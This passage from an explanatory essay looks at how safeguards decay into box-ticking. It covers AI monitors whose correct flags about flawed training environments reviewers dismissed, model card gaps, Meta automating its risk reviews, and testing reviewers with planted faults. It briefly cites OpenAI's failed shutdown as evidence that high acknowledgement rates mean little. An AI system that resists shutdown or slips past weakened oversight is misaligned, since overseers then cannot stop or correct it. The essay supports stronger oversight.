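A second automated check, like the later stages of OpenAI's monitor, can reduce the alerts to a number that reviewers can read carefully. If it passes on 95% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, reviewers get about 29 alerts, of which eight or nine are real.

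Anthropic's automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Workload is a more likely cause of this than the rarity of real problems, because the review system was already under strain and dismissing a flag is quicker than repairing an environment. Rarity probably can't explain it, since more than a tenth of Anthropic's environments needed repairs during the April freeze. If 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and the monitor catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, two-thirds of its flags are still correct.

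Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work with the environments' owners to make the monitors more precise. Both should help. But with stricter criteria alone, reviewers might only learn which reason to enter on the form, so Anthropic would also need a second person to recheck a sample of dismissals.

### Model cards: software fills in the easy parts

A model card is a short document that describes a model's training, intended uses and limitations. Hugging Face provides a template, and its Transformers library can write a first draft automatically. The draft includes the training settings but has only the placeholder "More information needed" where the developer should describe intended uses and limitations.

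*Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) found that about 74% of the Hugging Face cards it examined had the training section filled in, but only 17% had filled in limitations, 15% evaluation and 2% environmental impact. The automatic draft is probably one reason for the difference, but developers also already know their training settings, whereas they would have to investigate a model's limitations.

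Fewer than half of the models in Liang and colleagues' data had a card, though the models with cards accounted for about 90% of downloads. An earlier study, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), found documentation for about 40% of models and 28% of datasets. Even a filled-in section isn't necessarily a good one, since a developer can write "may produce biased output" under limitations for any language model without testing it.

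### Meta automates its risk reviews

For years, specialists at Meta reviewed new features for risks to privacy and to users before release. In May 2025, NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements. Before launch, the team itself would confirm that it had met them.

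Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta evaluates them mainly on other things. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for new and complicated issues. Internal documents seen by NPR suggested that the company was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. It may not have gone ahead, and neither the reply nor the documents show how many risks the new system would miss.

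Meta's argument is reasonable if the reviewers stay. Suppose they have 2,000 hours a month for 1,000 reviews, or two hours each. If software takes over 900 routine cases, they can spend 20 hours on each of the 100 hard ones. If the company also cuts reviewers' hours by 90%, each hard case gets two hours, as before. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation meant it needed fewer people in some areas.

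The sorting has to be accurate too. If 5% of the 900 "routine" cases are serious, 45 serious cases get no human review. A team that fills in the questionnaire also has a reason to describe its product as routine.

### A weak check may still be worth having

The likely alternative to an imperfect safeguard is no safeguard, but critics of box-ticking sometimes compare it with an ideal one. A check that prevents 10% of harm is better than nothing if it takes little effort and doesn't make people less careful. Even a dull form can prompt an engineer to consider a question for the first time, and it leaves a record that investigators can use later, as they did with Anthropic's test transcripts.

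Some safeguards, such as the insurer's network block, work without anyone's attention, so they are much less likely than a form to become box-ticking. A sensible platform group would use exact rules wherever it can and save its reviewers' attention for decisions that need judgement.

### How to tell whether a safeguard still works

Completion rates don't show whether a safeguard works or has become a formality, because they can reach 100% in either case. A better test is to plant faults and see whether the safeguard catches them. Airports do this with X-ray machines that insert fake images of weapons into scans of real bags, then display a message showing the screener whether the image was a test. The insurer could mix invented harmful transcripts into its reviewers' queue, or submit an agent with a known flaw to the release gate.

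If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted faults, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. That is precise enough to show whether reviewers are paying attention. The rate will probably overstate how well they catch new kinds of fault, because the platform group can only plant faults it has thought of. Planting faults regularly also makes real problems seem less rare, which may help reviewers spot them.

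The platform group should also track how many alerts led someone to stop a job or fix a fault, and how long that took. These are better measures than the acknowledgement rate, which means little even when it is high, as OpenAI's failed shutdown in September showed. If a second reviewer overturns many of the dismissals in a random sample, the first reviewers are probably dismissing alerts without checking them properly.

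Finally, the group needs a measure of harm that doesn't come from the safeguard's own records. In Ontario, hospitals recorded deaths separately from the checklist, so the researchers could find out whether it had reduced them. The insurer could use customer complaints, reversed payments and the results of outside security tests for its refund agent. Serious incidents may be too rare to show a trend, so the insurer would have to count minor ones too.

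The insurer could first introduce a new check to half the teams, chosen at random, and use the other half as a comparison group. If wrong refunds fall equally in both halves, the check probably isn't the reason. The platform group could then watch a few teams use the check, as the English researchers did in operating theatres, before deciding whether to fix or remove it.
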